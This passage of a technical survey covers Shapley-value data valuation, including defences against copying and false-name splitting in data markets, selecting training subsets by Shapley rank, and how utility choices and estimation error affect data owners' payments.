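where Ū(s) is the average utility of s records. On a learning curve that flattens out, this means that the gain from each extra record shrinks by less and less. The hospitals' gains of 8, 4, 2 and 1 points shrink by 4, then 2, then 1.

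To prevent the attack, Lee and colleagues require five properties of a rule that values groups. Efficiency and linearity are the same as before, with groups in place of records. The other three are:

- Null player: a group gets zero if no subset of its records ever changes the utility.
- Symmetry: two groups of the same size get the same value if their records can be paired so that replacing any of them with their partners never changes the utility.
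- Faithfulness: a group's value does not depend on how the other owners divide their records.

Only one rule has all five. It gives a group the sum of its members' individual Shapley values.

This follows from the properties. If everyone else's data is split into single records, then by faithfulness the value of a group S does not change, and each outside record has the same value as it would if S were split too. When every group is a single record, the properties reduce to Shapley's, so each outside record gets its ordinary Shapley value. By efficiency, S gets the rest of the total, which is the sum of its own records' Shapley values.

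This method satisfies only a weaker version of the group properties. A group that as a whole adds nothing to any coalition of other groups can still receive a payment, because some of its records may add something by themselves. The values are also harder to compute, since every record is a player again. Lee and colleagues developed an algorithm that estimates a group's total directly. For a group that makes up a fixed share of n records, it needs slightly more than n utility evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, whereas adding up individual estimates needs about n². In artificial games with 64 to 256 players and a budget of 20,000 evaluations, the algorithm had the lowest errors overall among eight methods.

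They tested the rule on royalties for generated images. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on 30 logo images from each of four brands, and measured how likely each model was to produce a given brand's logos. They then split each of the Google and Sprite image sets into groups of 20 and 10. When each group counted as a player, the split raised the two brands' shares so much that both received more than Vodafone for images prompted as Vodafone logos. When they added up individual values instead, the shares hardly changed.

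In a second experiment, which involved no cheating, Lee and colleagues grouped 442 diabetes patients in seven ways, using combinations of sex, age and body mass index, and asked which age group contributed most to predicting the disease's progress. The young always ranked first when the researchers valued patients individually and summed the values, but when they treated each group as a single player, the young, the middle-aged and the old each ranked first under at least one grouping.

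Summing the values of individual records doesn't stop copying, and it lets an owner gain from copies without using a false name. Suppose one of the two photograph owners submits her photograph twice under her own name. If each owner is one player, the two are still interchangeable and get 0.3 each. If the market adds up the values of individual records, she gets 0.4. Treating owners as players blocks this open copying but rewards owners who split their records under false names. Adding up record values removes that reward but pays for every copy. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates before scoring, and say that stopping both attacks for general utility functions is an open problem.

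### When one record comes from another

Sometimes everyone knows which record is the copy, as when a company enlarges a set of photographs by rotating them. The Shapley value's symmetry rule still gives an exact copy the same value as its source. Asymmetric Data Shapley drops this rule between records that have different places in a known order.

The market first sorts the records into groups, with sources before anything derived from them. It then averages marginal contributions only over the orders of arrival in which earlier groups come first. For a record i in group G, with E standing for all the records in earlier groups, the score is

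s(i) = (1/|G|) × sum over all S in G without i of [U(E with S and i) − U(E with S)] / C(|G| − 1, |S|)

where C counts combinations, as before. This is the ordinary Shapley value within the group, played with everything in E already present. Each group's scores add up to exactly what the group adds to the earlier ones. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Value*, prove that, for a given order of groups, this is the only efficient and linear rule that has the null-player property and symmetry within groups. Both of those conditions apply only to coalitions that include all the earlier groups.

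If the two photographs are in the first group and the extra copy is in the second, the copy scores 0 and the owners keep 0.3 each. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* applies this to a packager who collects other people's data, processes it and sells the resulting model. If the packager only duplicates the dataset and the model does not change, ordinary Data Shapley gives the packager half of the value. In a test with 500 images of digits and a five-nearest-neighbour classifier, the data creators' share under ordinary Data Shapley shrank with each duplication. Under the asymmetric rule, they kept the full value of their data, and the packager was credited only with the slight change in accuracy that the duplicates caused.

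Zheng and colleagues also value services such as removing duplicate records. In 100 simulated markets, two contributors supplied partly overlapping sets of digit images, some with conflicting labels. A service removed the duplicates, and another party then submitted a copy of the cleaned data. Ordinary Data Shapley gave the copy about 0.14 of the 0.38 total, cut the contributors' payment by roughly a third and left the service with almost nothing. The asymmetric rule gave the copy zero and paid the service for the accuracy it added.

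It is debatable whether the service should get all of that gain, because it can remove duplicates only if someone has supplied the images. Ordinary Data Shapley would split the gain, while the asymmetric rule gives all of it to whoever comes later. For substitutes, the asymmetric rule instead gives everything to the earliest owner. If three owners supply traffic records for July, August and September, the July owner's payment does not fall as later data arrives, but an August owner with equally good records could receive very little, simply for being late.

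The asymmetric Shapley rule suits a buyer who already has the earlier data, because ordinary Shapley scores give an example credit for information the buyer already has. In tests on three datasets, Zheng and colleagues added derived examples to data that an organisation already owned, starting with the highest-scoring examples. Accuracy was generally better with asymmetric scores than with ordinary Shapley scores, leave-one-out scores or random choice.

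They also simulated a company that bought one of three sets of product ratings in each of 30 rounds to fine-tune a language model. Buying by asymmetric scores gave lower errors than buying by LOO scores or at random for all four models tested. But the three sets in each round formed a single group, so this amounts to computing the ordinary Shapley value each round, starting from the current model. Zheng and colleagues did not compare it with Data Shapley over all 30 rounds, which would have required too many training runs.

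The rule depends on reliable records of where data came from. If the copier hides the copy's origin and the copy ends up in the first group, she collects 0.4 as before. A market that can identify an exact copy could also delete it, so the rule is most useful for altered data that adds something new.

Zheng and colleagues also allow for uncertainty about the order. If the market can assign probabilities to the possible orders, they average the scores over them. Otherwise they report a range. For example, if two people each claim to have taken the photograph and accuse the other of copying it, whoever came first gets 0.6 and the other gets nothing. Without further evidence, each payment could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. If the two claims are equally likely, each person gets 0.3, the same as under the ordinary Shapley value.

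## Picking a training subset by Shapley rank

Copied records can cost a buyer money, and they can also take the place of more useful records in the training set. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 patient records and can train on only 400. The usual practice is to compute every record's Shapley value and keep the 400 highest. Those records have the largest total score of any 400. Wang and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper on data selection that this practice assumes a subset with a larger total score also has a higher utility.

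Picking a training subset by Shapley rank goes back to the removal and acquisition tests that Ghorbani and Zou ran in 2019. *Local Shapley* (2026) still uses it to check a new estimation method, training on the top-scored records first and adding the rest in descending order. Some studies found top-scored subsets clearly better than random ones, and others found no difference.

The Shapley properties do not guarantee that picking a subset by Shapley rank works. Efficiency fixes the sum of the scores for the full training set, not the utility of any smaller subset. Symmetry gives copies equal scores, so they rank next to each other. If B in the five-record example added 0.17 to every coalition instead of 0.3, the three copies of A would score 0.2 each and take the top three places. Their combined utility would be 0.6, compared with 0.77 for one copy of A and B.

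### Three clients in two games

Wang and colleagues give an example with three clients who each hold training data. The test cases come in equal numbers from three sources, X, Y and Z, and a model gets a source's cases right if it has trained on data from that source. In the separate game, client 1 holds data from X, client 2 from Y and client 3 from Z. In the overlapping game, clients 1 and 2 both hold data from X and Y, and client 3 holds data from Z.

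| Clients in the coalition | Separate game | Overlapping game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both games, so a buyer who sees only the scores cannot tell the games apart. In the overlapping game, clients 1 and 2 split the 2/3 for X and Y equally, and client 3 adds 1/3 to any coalition it joins. A buyer who can afford two clients' data can choose any pair in the separate game. In the overlapping game, clients 1 and 2 together reach only 2/3, while client 3 with either of them reaches 1.

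The two columns differ only by a bonus of 1/3, which the overlapping game adds to every coalition that contains exactly one of clients 1 and 2. Client 1 adds the bonus when it arrives before client 2 and removes it when it arrives after, so its average effect on the bonus over all orders is zero. The same is true of client 2, and client 3 never affects the bonus.

For any group of two or more records, adding the same bonus to the value of every coalition that contains exactly one member of the group leaves every Shapley value unchanged. When records are added one at a time in random order, the bonus raises the marginal contribution of the first group member, lowers that of the second by the same amount, and affects no other record. Each member is equally likely to come first or second, so the changes average to zero.

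### Why no test on the scores beats guessing

Suppose an analyst knows only the Shapley scores and must decide whether subset P is worse than subset Q. Wang and colleagues judge a decision procedure by the sum of two probabilities, its lowest chance of a right answer among all utility functions for which P is worse and its lowest chance among those for which P is not worse. Tossing a coin gives 1/2 for each, a sum of 1, and they prove that no procedure, random or not, can do better.

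The proof uses the bonuses and the fact that every list of scores comes from some utility function. We can choose a group of records of which P contains exactly one and Q contains none or several. A large enough bonus for that group makes P better than Q, and a large enough penalty makes P worse, but neither changes any score. The analyst therefore sees the same scores in both cases. If her procedure outputs "worse" with probability p, it is right with probability p when P is worse and 1 − p when P is better.

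The underlying cause is the loss of information that Li and colleagues object to. With 200 records, the Shapley value reduces more than 10⁶⁰ subset utilities to 200 scores.

The theorem needs at least three records, although the paper does not mention this. With two, the difference between the scores equals the difference between the records' utilities on their own, so the scores identify the better record. The proof also allows bonuses of any size, whereas accuracy must stay between 0 and 1. Within those limits, the scores sometimes determine every coalition's utility. If a record has a score of 1, for example, it must add 1 to the utility of every coalition it joins. But the three clients' utilities are all possible accuracies, and the buyer still cannot tell from their scores which pair to choose.

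Wang and colleagues extend the result to semivalues whose weights agree across data sets of different sizes, so adding a useless record leaves the other scores unchanged. These semivalues include leave-one-out (LOO) scores and the Banzhaf value. The extension fails for LOO scores when P and Q each leave out a single record. Each score is exactly the loss from leaving that record out, so comparing the two scores identifies the better subset.

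### Data for which the ranking is right

The theorem allows any utility function, so its practical relevance depends on which utility functions real data produce. Wang and colleagues identify two kinds for which the Shapley ranking is correct.

In the first kind, k of the records are clean and the rest are bad, for example because they are mislabeled. Replacing a bad record with a clean one never lowers the utility, whatever else is in the training set. The k records with the highest Shapley values are then the best subset of size k, because any set of k records can be turned into the clean set by swapping its bad records for clean ones one at a time, and no swap lowers the utility.

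The Shapley ranking also puts clean records above bad ones. A clean record's score minus a bad one's is a weighted sum of the gains from replacing the bad record with the clean one in different training subsets, and none of these gains is negative. Every such subset has a positive weight, so the two records tie only if swapping them never changes performance. Leave-one-out (LOO) ignores most subsets, so it can give both records the same score even when swapping them would improve performance on some subsets.

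This guarantee covers only one subset size. A hospital that has 1,500 clean records and wants to train on 400 must still choose among the clean ones, and the theorem doesn't determine which to use.

In the second kind of utility function, each record i has a fixed weight w(i), and a subset's utility depends only on its total weight:

U(S) = f(w₀ + sum of w(i) over the records in S)

Here f is any non-decreasing function and w₀ is a constant. Wang and colleagues call a utility of this form a monotonically transformed modular function. A record with a larger weight is at least as good as one with a smaller weight in every coalition, so the Shapley value ranks the records by weight. For every k, the top k records are therefore the best subset of that size.

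Some models behave this way on a single test case. In a kernel classifier, each training record votes for its own label, and records more similar to the test case get more weight. The prediction is correct if the votes for the correct label outweigh the others, which depends only on a sum of weights.

The five records do not fit the formula, because each copy of A would need a larger weight than B to be the best single record, but a smaller one for B to belong in the best pair. The formula does fit each of the ten test questions separately, and fails only when they are added together. For example, the model answers any one of the first six questions whenever the coalition holds at least one copy of A.

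Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, measure how far a game is from a plain sum. They assume that the game is submodular, that no record lowers the utility and that every record has some utility alone. The curvature c is then

c = 1 − (the smallest value, over all records, of LOO(i) / U(i alone))

If every record adds the same amount last as it does first, c is 0. They prove that the top k records by any semivalue have at least (1 − c)² of the utility of the best k. The argument is short:

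1. A record's contribution to any coalition lies between its LOO score and its utility alone. It is therefore at least (1 − c) times its utility alone. The same limits apply to its semivalue, which is an average of contributions.
2. The top k records together have at least (1 − c) times the sum of their utilities alone, and so at least (1 − c) times the sum of their scores.
3. The best k records cannot have a larger sum of scores than the top k. Their own sum is at least (1 − c) times the sum of their utilities alone, which is at least their joint utility.

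With a curvature of 0.2, the guarantee is 64% of the best possible utility, and with 0.5 it is 25%. One exact copy of a training point reduces the guarantee to zero, because the copy's LOO score is zero, which makes the curvature 1. The guarantee is the same for LOO and the Shapley value, so it isn't a reason to prefer either.

### Clean labels and flipped labels

To test the theory, Wang and colleagues took 200 training records and 2,000 validation records from each of seven data sets. They estimated the Shapley values for a logistic regression from 40,000 utility samples, a large number meant to keep estimation error small. For comparison, they drew 50,000 random subsets of each size and recorded the average and highest utility. They then repeated the test after flipping some of the training labels.

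With clean labels, the subsets picked by Shapley score were about as accurate as the average random subset, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse, and far less accurate than the best random one. With a large share of the labels flipped, they matched or beat the best of the 50,000 random subsets. A small neural network gave similar results. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on the same validation records they used to compute the scores. This should favour the Shapley value, so its poor results on clean data are stronger evidence against using it there.

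Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenDataVal*, compared 11 scoring rules and rated Data Shapley "much better" than random scores at ordering records for removal and for addition. They flipped 20% of the labels before both tests. They removed records from the highest score down and added them from the lowest score up, so the model never trained on a small set of top-scored records. The tests show that low-scored records make poor training sets, but a buyer relies on top-scored records making good ones.

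Data-OOB scores a record by how well models trained without it predict its label. It did best in the addition test but often did worse than random in the removal test. Jiang and colleagues conclude that no rule is best for every task.

Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value*, scored 2,000 chest X-rays by how much they helped a logistic regression detect pneumonia. About 41.5% of the images had negative scores, and removing the lowest-scored ones improved accuracy on a separate test set. Three radiologists then relabelled 300 images and found wrong labels on 65 of the 100 lowest-scored images, 22 of the 100 highest-scored and 20 of 100 chosen at random.

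The 100 highest-scored images were all labelled "pneumonia". Only 10% of the training images had that label, against about half of the validation images, so each one was valuable. A training set of only the top 100 would have contained no images labelled as free of pneumonia. The 22 wrongly labelled images in the top 100 still showed some abnormality, which probably made them useful because real cases were scarce.

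Chi and colleagues computed the exact order of adding records that gives the highest average utility over all subset sizes, working backwards from the full set. This requires the utility of every coalition, so it is feasible only for very small training sets. They compared the best order with nine baselines on eight data sets, including Data Shapley, the Banzhaf value, LOO and random choice. On each data set, the best baseline fell short of the best order by 8.39% to 23.76%. Data Shapley was the best baseline on three data sets, and random choice beat every scoring rule on another.

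Chi and colleagues also made records more alike by moving each one's features towards the average of its class. As the records went from distinct to identical within each class, the average accuracy of subsets chosen by Shapley value fell from 0.738 to 0.595. Accuracy fell to almost the same level for subsets chosen by the Banzhaf value and Beta Shapley. Chi and colleagues treat similarity as a stand-in for curvature, which they did not measure. Some of the fall may come from the averaging itself, which removes information that any selection method would need.

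Wang and colleagues suggest a way to check in advance whether a data set suits the ranking. They reuse the utility samples from the Shapley estimate to fit a function of the total-weight form, then measure how much of the variation in utility the fit leaves unexplained. They tried this on 200 versions of each data set, with 0 to 50% of the labels flipped. The better the fit, the closer the top-scored subset came to the best random one. When the fit was poor, the ranking sometimes worked and sometimes failed.

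They also prove an upper limit on the unexplained share, based on how strongly the utilities of overlapping subsets correlate. That limit never drops below half of the variation, even when the utility is a plain sum, so the experiments are better evidence. Wang and colleagues caution that the check is less reliable for comparing data from different fields.

### A score for each test case

Tian and colleagues accept that one score per record is too little information and propose keeping more. Their method, NASH, gives each record a separate Shapley value for every test case, where the utility is 1 if the model gets that case right and 0 if it does not. In the three-client example, these scores distinguish the two games:

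| | Score on X cases | Score on Y cases | Score on Z cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1, separate game | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Client 2, separate game | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Clients 1 and 2, overlapping game (each) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Client 3, both games | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The separate scores need no extra training runs, because each run already shows which test cases the model gets right. Data Shapley computes the same results and then averages them.

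The obvious way to use the new scores, choosing the k records whose total score is highest on average over the test cases, selects the same subset as Data Shapley. Averaging a subset's totals over the test cases gives the same result as averaging each record's scores first and then adding them up. By additivity, a record's average score is its ordinary Shapley value, so the subset with the highest average total consists of the k records with the highest Shapley values.

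In the overlapping game, clients 1 and 2 have totals of 1, 1 and 0 on X, Y and Z, while clients 1 and 3 have 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Both pairs average 2/3, but clients 1 and 3 get every case right. A total of 1/2 is enough for X, so the extra half from client 2 is wasted. Additivity justifies merging the test cases into one score, but the merged score doesn't show where a subset has more than it needs and where it has nothing. That information may not matter for dividing a payment, but choosing a subset requires it.

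Tian and colleagues therefore want to count the test cases on which a subset's total reaches a threshold. They assume that, for a given test case, each training record either never hurts or never helps. To check this on one data set, they sampled 10,000 contributions for every pair of training record and test case. At most 0.16% of any training record's sampled contributions broke the rule. Under this assumption, they prove that some threshold separates right predictions from wrong ones with a bounded error rate.

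That limit is more useful when the scores vary less. In the paper's example, 400 records are chosen out of 2,000, and subsets that get the case right have an average total 0.25 above those that get it wrong. If the scores are spread evenly between −0.002 and 0.003, the formula gives an error rate of about 0.01%. If they are spread between −0.0095 and 0.0105, it gives about 50%, although the paper prints 0.4%. In a plot of actual subsets, the totals separated right predictions from wrong ones well.

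The thresholds differ between test cases, and finding them would take many more samples. NASH replaces them with a curve F, which stands for the chance that a given total is enough, and looks for the subset of size k with the largest

sum over test cases v of F(sum of s(i, v) over the records in the subset)

The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, as accuracy usually does when a training set grows. Tian and colleagues use F(x) = −exp(−λx), where the engineer sets λ, and report that the results are not sensitive to its value. They build the subset greedily, adding the record that raises the sum most at each step. If no score is negative, the greedy subset achieves at least 63% of the largest possible improvement over an empty subset.

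The five records show the effect. On each of the first six questions, a copy of A has a score of 1/3. B has a score of 1 on each of its three questions, and D scores 0 throughout. With λ = 3, the gains from adding each record are:

| Already chosen | Another copy of A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.79 | 2.85 | 0 |
| One copy of A | 1.40 | 2.85 | 0 |
| One copy of A, and B | 1.40 | – | 0 |

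NASH picks a copy of A, then B, which gives the best subset of every size. A ranking that gives each record a single score can't do this if identical records get the same score. If the curve were replaced by a straight line, adding a copy of A would always gain 2 and adding B would always gain 3, ten times their Shapley values, so B would come first. B also comes first if λ is below about 1.44, because the curve is then too close to a straight line.

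Tian and colleagues tested NASH on data with no added noise, where Data Shapley tends to do badly. They used logistic regression on three small classification sets of 200 training records each, and ridge regression on two sets with numerical answers. They also fine-tuned BERT to classify movie reviews and detect paraphrases, and Llama-2-7B to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The largest training pool for the three language tasks had 8,530 sentences. They approximated the language models' scores to avoid fine-tuning a model for each coalition.

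In the main classification tests, NASH beat random choice and Data Shapley at every subset size. On the language tasks it also beat influence functions, TracIn and a method that scores training records by comparing the network's internal representations of them with that of the test case. Data Shapley beat several of these rivals on two of the three language tasks, probably because those data sets already contain some poor records. When Tian and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the labels, Data Shapley improved relative to random choice, but NASH still did better than Data Shapley.

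The same approach improved the Banzhaf value, and it improved Beta Shapley when most of the weight was on small coalitions. Beta(1, 16), which puts most of its weight on large coalitions, still performed poorly. A power law and a logarithm both worked less well than the exponential curve but better than a straight line.

These comparisons measure accuracy on the same validation cases used to compute the scores. NASH adapts its choice to each of those cases, so it can overfit them more easily than Data Shapley can, and its lead may be smaller on new data.

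Keeping a separate score for each test case still loses some information. Suppose a model answers one question only if it has trained on two particular photographs, and answers another if it has trained on either of two others. Each of the four photographs scores 1/2 on its own question. The curve treats the second photograph of each pair as less valuable than the first, which is right when either one is enough but wrong when the model needs both. NASH therefore works best when redundant examples are more common than examples that help only in combination, as the flattening of most learning curves suggests they are.

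### Choosing by coverage

Chi and colleagues take a similar approach without Shapley values. They link a training record to a validation record if the two have the same label and are close enough, and they estimate a subset's utility as the share of validation records linked to at least one chosen record. A duplicate of a chosen record links to the same validation records, so it adds nothing to the estimate. They set the distance cut-off by comparing the estimates with the measured accuracy of random subsets, then add records greedily.

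These estimates had a mean squared error of 0.019, against 0.089 for the best estimate made by adding up a fixed value for each record. The method's advantage in selection was largest for small subsets. On a set of handwritten digits, it reached 80% accuracy with 25 records, while the rival rules needed nearly twice as many. With 500 records, the differences almost disappeared. Average accuracy over eight data sets was 0.828 for coverage, 0.821 for Beta Shapley and 0.820 for Data Shapley.

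Chi and colleagues also used a version of the method to pick 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting models averaged 63.89% on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.82% for models trained on randomly chosen examples. The gain is small, about one percentage point, but probably real, because accuracy varied by about 0.3 points between runs.

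## Performance measures and approximations behind the scores

The properties of the Shapley value hold for exact scores under one fixed utility function. An analyst must first choose that function, then estimate the scores, because computing them exactly takes too many training runs. Both steps can greatly change how much each data owner is paid.

### Choices that leave the model unchanged

Suppose a hospital has trained a model on 1,000 records and is satisfied with it. Diehl and Wilson point out that many different utility functions would have led the hospital to choose this model, yet each can divide the credit among the records differently. They vary three things, one at a time.

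The first is the treatment of very small coalitions. Nobody would use a model trained on three patients, so the hospital may give any coalition below some minimum size the same value as the empty coalition. The *OpenDataVal* software does this by default for coalitions of fewer than five records.

In the five-record example, suppose that single records have zero utility and larger coalitions keep their utility. The second record to arrive then gets credit for its own contribution and the first record's. D arrives second in a fifth of the orders, and the record before it is worth 0.525 on average (0.6 if it is a copy of A, 0.3 if it is B), so D's score is 0.525/5 = 0.105.

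| Minimum size | Each copy of A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Two records | 0.155 | 0.33 | 0.105 |

D's owner would collect $105 of the $900 for a record that never helps to answer a question. This violates no axiom, because D now helps coalitions reach the minimum size and so is no longer a null player. The record that brings a coalition up to that size gets credit for everything the coalition can do by then, and every record is equally likely to be that one. Raising the minimum therefore divides the early gains more equally, and the early gains are usually most of the total.

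The second choice is the scale of the performance measure. An analyst can judge a regression by its mean squared error or by the square root of that number, and both put any set of models in the same order. The third is the cost of a false alarm. For a yes-or-no prediction, Diehl and Wilson use a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = (true positive rate) − p/(1 − p) × (false positive rate)

With p = 0.5 the two rates have equal weight, and with p = 0.6 the false positive rate counts 1.5 times as much. People seldom agree on exactly how bad a false alarm is, so a range of values for p is defensible.

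Diehl and Wilson tested these choices on three classification and two regression data sets. They tried minimum sizes of up to a tenth of the data, both versions of the squared error, and 100 values of p between 0.5 and 0.6. To compare data sets, they scaled the scores to make the average payout 1, then measured the gap between each record's highest and lowest payout. On the credit data set, changing only the minimum size could move the median person's payout by about 5 times the average payout, and some people's by up to 15 times. The combined payouts of random groups containing a tenth of the records also changed, so the individual shifts did not fully cancel out.

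The choice of utility function also changed the rankings. Across all the data sets and all three choices, a "drop the bottom 10%" rule would keep between 2% and 5% of records under one utility function and delete them under another. With 1,000 records, the rule deletes 100, and 20 to 50 records are kept or deleted depending on the choice. The Banzhaf value gave much steadier rankings than the Shapley value when the minimum size changed, because it gives small coalitions very little weight, but it was no steadier under the other two choices.

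### Rescaling the performance measure

Rescaling the utility U with an increasing function does not change a leave-one-out (LOO) ranking. The LOO score of record i is U(N) − U(N without i), and U(N) is the same for every record. The ranking therefore depends only on the order of the values U(N without i), which an increasing function preserves.

The Shapley value adds up differences in utility from different parts of the scale, and a nonlinear rescaling can stretch some of them more than others. For example, suppose a model predicts the mean of its training points, 1, 1 and 4, and the right answer is 2.2. Utility can be measured as the fall in error from a starting prediction of 0, using either the squared error or its square root.

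| Rule and measure | Each 1 | The 4 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, squared error | 1.68 | 1.45 | The 1s |
| Shapley value, root of squared error | 0.62 | 0.77 | The 4 |
| LOO, squared error | 0.05 | 1.40 | The 4 |
| LOO, root of squared error | 0.10 | 1.00 | The 4 |

Each 1 gets most of its credit for moving the prediction from 0 to 1, when the error is still large. Squaring magnifies large errors, so it favours the 1s. The 4 gets more of its credit when the prediction is near the right answer, where taking the square root gives small improvements more weight.

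Rules about small coalitions also don't affect LOO scores, which use only the full set and the sets one record smaller. LOO scores still handle copies poorly, and they still depend on the test set and on the penalty for a false alarm, a dependence that Diehl and Wilson regard as intrinsic to the task.

### Searching for a favourable utility function

If several utility functions are defensible, a dishonest analyst can pick the one that pays her friends best. Diehl and Wilson call a set of utility functions gameable if, for any group of records, she can efficiently find the function in the set that favours the group most. The number of additional utility evaluations she needs must grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of records, n, whereas exact scoring takes 2ⁿ evaluations. When she works from a sample of coalitions, the definition allows a small error and a small chance of failure.

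All three kinds of choice are provably gameable when the goal is to raise a group's total score. For the rescaling, the proof assumes that the candidates form a short fixed list, so trying every one is enough. The other two cases use the structure of the scores.

The analyst can compute the scores for every possible minimum coalition size from one set of training runs. She stores the average utility of the coalitions of each size, with and without each record, and replaces the averages for sizes below the chosen minimum with the utility of the empty coalition. Net benefit gives false alarms a weight of p/(1 − p). Because Shapley values are additive, a record's score under net benefit is its score under the true positive rate minus this weight times its score under the false positive rate. A group's total score is therefore linear in the weight, so it is highest at one end of the permitted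 range.

An honest analyst can use the same calculations to report how much each payment could change. Diehl and Wilson suggest this as a test of robustness, and they praise the chest X-ray study by Tang and colleagues for repeating its valuation with other models and test sets. They say that analysts often skip this step, probably because a single valuation already takes so much computation.

### Accuracy or F1

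The choice of performance measure can change how training records are ranked, even when nobody is trying to manipulate the result. In their 2025 paper on the choice of utility, Tamine and colleagues scored the records in eight data sets, once by accuracy and once by F1, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is −1 when the order is reversed. Under the Shapley value, the correlation ranged from 0.95 on the Breast data set to −0.47 on a credit data set, where records that ranked high by accuracy tended to rank low by F1. Under the Banzhaf value, the correlation on the credit data was 0.87.

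Let π be the share of test patients who are sick, γ the share the model flags as sick, and λ the share it flags correctly. Then

accuracy = 1 − π + 2λ − γ

F1 = 2λ / (π + γ)

If adding a record makes the model flag ten more patients, three of whom are sick, accuracy falls because the model gains three right answers and loses seven. F1 rises if it was below 0.6. The same record can therefore have a negative Shapley value under accuracy and a positive one under F1.

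Tamine and colleagues approximate each performance measure by a weighted sum of λ and γ, so by additivity a record's score is the same weighted sum of its scores under λ and γ. They plot each record as a point with those two scores as its coordinates. Each measure then corresponds to a direction in the plane, and the order of the points along that direction is the ranking. Changing the measure turns the direction, and two records swap places when it passes the perpendicular to the line between them. If the order changes little as the direction turns, the analyst can trust the ranking without deciding which measure is best. If it changes a lot, Tamine and colleagues conclude that the scores are not a reliable guide for that data set.

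### Noisy test data and missing values

Shen and colleagues added random noise to the features of the validation records while keeping the training data and the model fixed. A market might add such noise to protect the privacy of the people in its validation set. With a five-nearest-neighbours classifier, the Shapley values shrank towards zero. Their average and spread both fell, and fewer were positive.

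Part of the shift follows from efficiency, which makes the average score equal to the gain of the full set divided by the number of training records. The average therefore has to fall if the model does worse on noisy validation records. The changes in spread and sign depend on where the noisy validation records lie. Near the boundary between two classes, noise changes which training records are the nearest neighbours, and positive and negative contributions start to cancel out. Away from the boundary, fewer training records end up with positive scores.

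Shen and colleagues propose a correction that rescales the scores to their original spread and shifts them until the same share is positive as in the original scores. The correction brought the distribution of scores much closer to the original on artificial data and on six real data sets. However, it requires the spread and the share of positive scores from the clean validation set, and a market that has those could use the clean scores directly.

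How the training data are prepared also affects the rankings. Naggita and LaChance deleted 1%, 10% or 30% of the values in nine complete data sets, then tried 12 ways of handling the gaps, such as dropping incomplete rows or filling in averages. Every pair of these methods they compared produced different rankings under LOO, the Banzhaf value and two approximations of the Shapley value. Even records with no missing values changed rank. On a survey about contraception, the Shapley rankings from two of the methods had a Kendall correlation of only 0.32. Some of that disagreement may be sampling error, since two random estimates of the same scores would also differ. Deleting the lowest-scoring 20% of the records made the classes less balanced in most of the data sets.

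Their remedy is the DValCard, a document that accompanies a set of data values and describes their purpose, how the analyst computed them and how well they perform, as a "model card" does for a trained model. A seller who reads that the buyer dropped incomplete rows can at least ask what her record would be worth if the buyer had handled those rows differently. Diehl and Wilson doubt that transparency is enough if the analyst may still choose any utility function. They suggest agreeing on the function with the people affected, recording how the analyst arrived at it, or setting standards for particular fields.

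### Estimating scores from random orders

Once the game is fixed, the analyst still has to estimate the scores, and the estimates may not satisfy the axioms that exact Shapley values do. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, calls this "the greatest unresolved issue" in applications of the rule, because most authors justify the rule by its axioms and then compute an approximation.

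The simplest method draws some random orders of arrival and averages each record's contributions over them. Suppose an analyst draws only two orders of the five records: A1, B, D, A2, A3 and then A2, A1, B, A3, D. Her estimates are 0.3 for A1, A2 and B, and 0 for A3 and D.

The contributions in any single order sum to 0.9, the utility of the full set, so the estimates do too. Efficiency therefore holds exactly, however few orders she draws. D's estimate is exactly zero because D adds zero in every order. Additivity also holds exactly if she uses the same orders for both utility functions.

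The estimates satisfy symmetry only on average. A3 is identical to A1 but gets nothing because it happened to arrive late in both orders. With 100 orders, the standard error of A1's score is about 0.028, or $28 on a true payment of $200, and reducing it to $1 would take about 80,000 orders. An analyst who knows that the three records are copies can average their estimates, which restores symmetry without changing the total. She can't do this for records that are interchangeable but don't look alike.

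The error has to shrink as the number of owners grows, because each owner's Shapley value shrinks too. Tamine and colleagues (2026) show that in a large market with n owners, an owner's value typically falls in proportion to log n / n. Adding her data to a coalition of k other owners changes the pool by a fraction of about 1/k, and the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on over n coalition sizes is about log n / n. That average is roughly 0.28 with 10 owners and 0.0075 with 1,000, so an error of 0.01 that hardly matters in the smaller market could exceed the whole payment in the larger one. Their result assumes that the utility depends smoothly on the mix of data in the pool and not on its size.

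The truncation shortcut that Ghorbani and Zou used stops each order once the utility is within a set tolerance of the full set's utility. The credits in that order then add up to the utility at the stopping point, so their total is off by at most the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, the error is at most $10 of the $900. A null player still gets zero. Additivity no longer holds exactly, because the stopping point depends on the utility function and the same order may stop earlier for one test than for another.

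Random orders waste information, as Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"*, explain. Each trained model helps to score at most two records, the one that has just arrived and the one that comes next. For a fixed overall error, the number of training runs grows roughly as n² log n. The 2019 paper by Jia and colleagues has an alternative called group testing, which grows as n (log n)². It works as follows:

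1. Draw a coalition size k with probability proportional to 1/k + 1/(n − k), then a random coalition of that size, and train one model on it.
2. For each pair of records, use the models whose coalitions contain exactly one of the two to estimate the difference between their scores.
3. Find scores that match these differences and add up to the utility of the full set.

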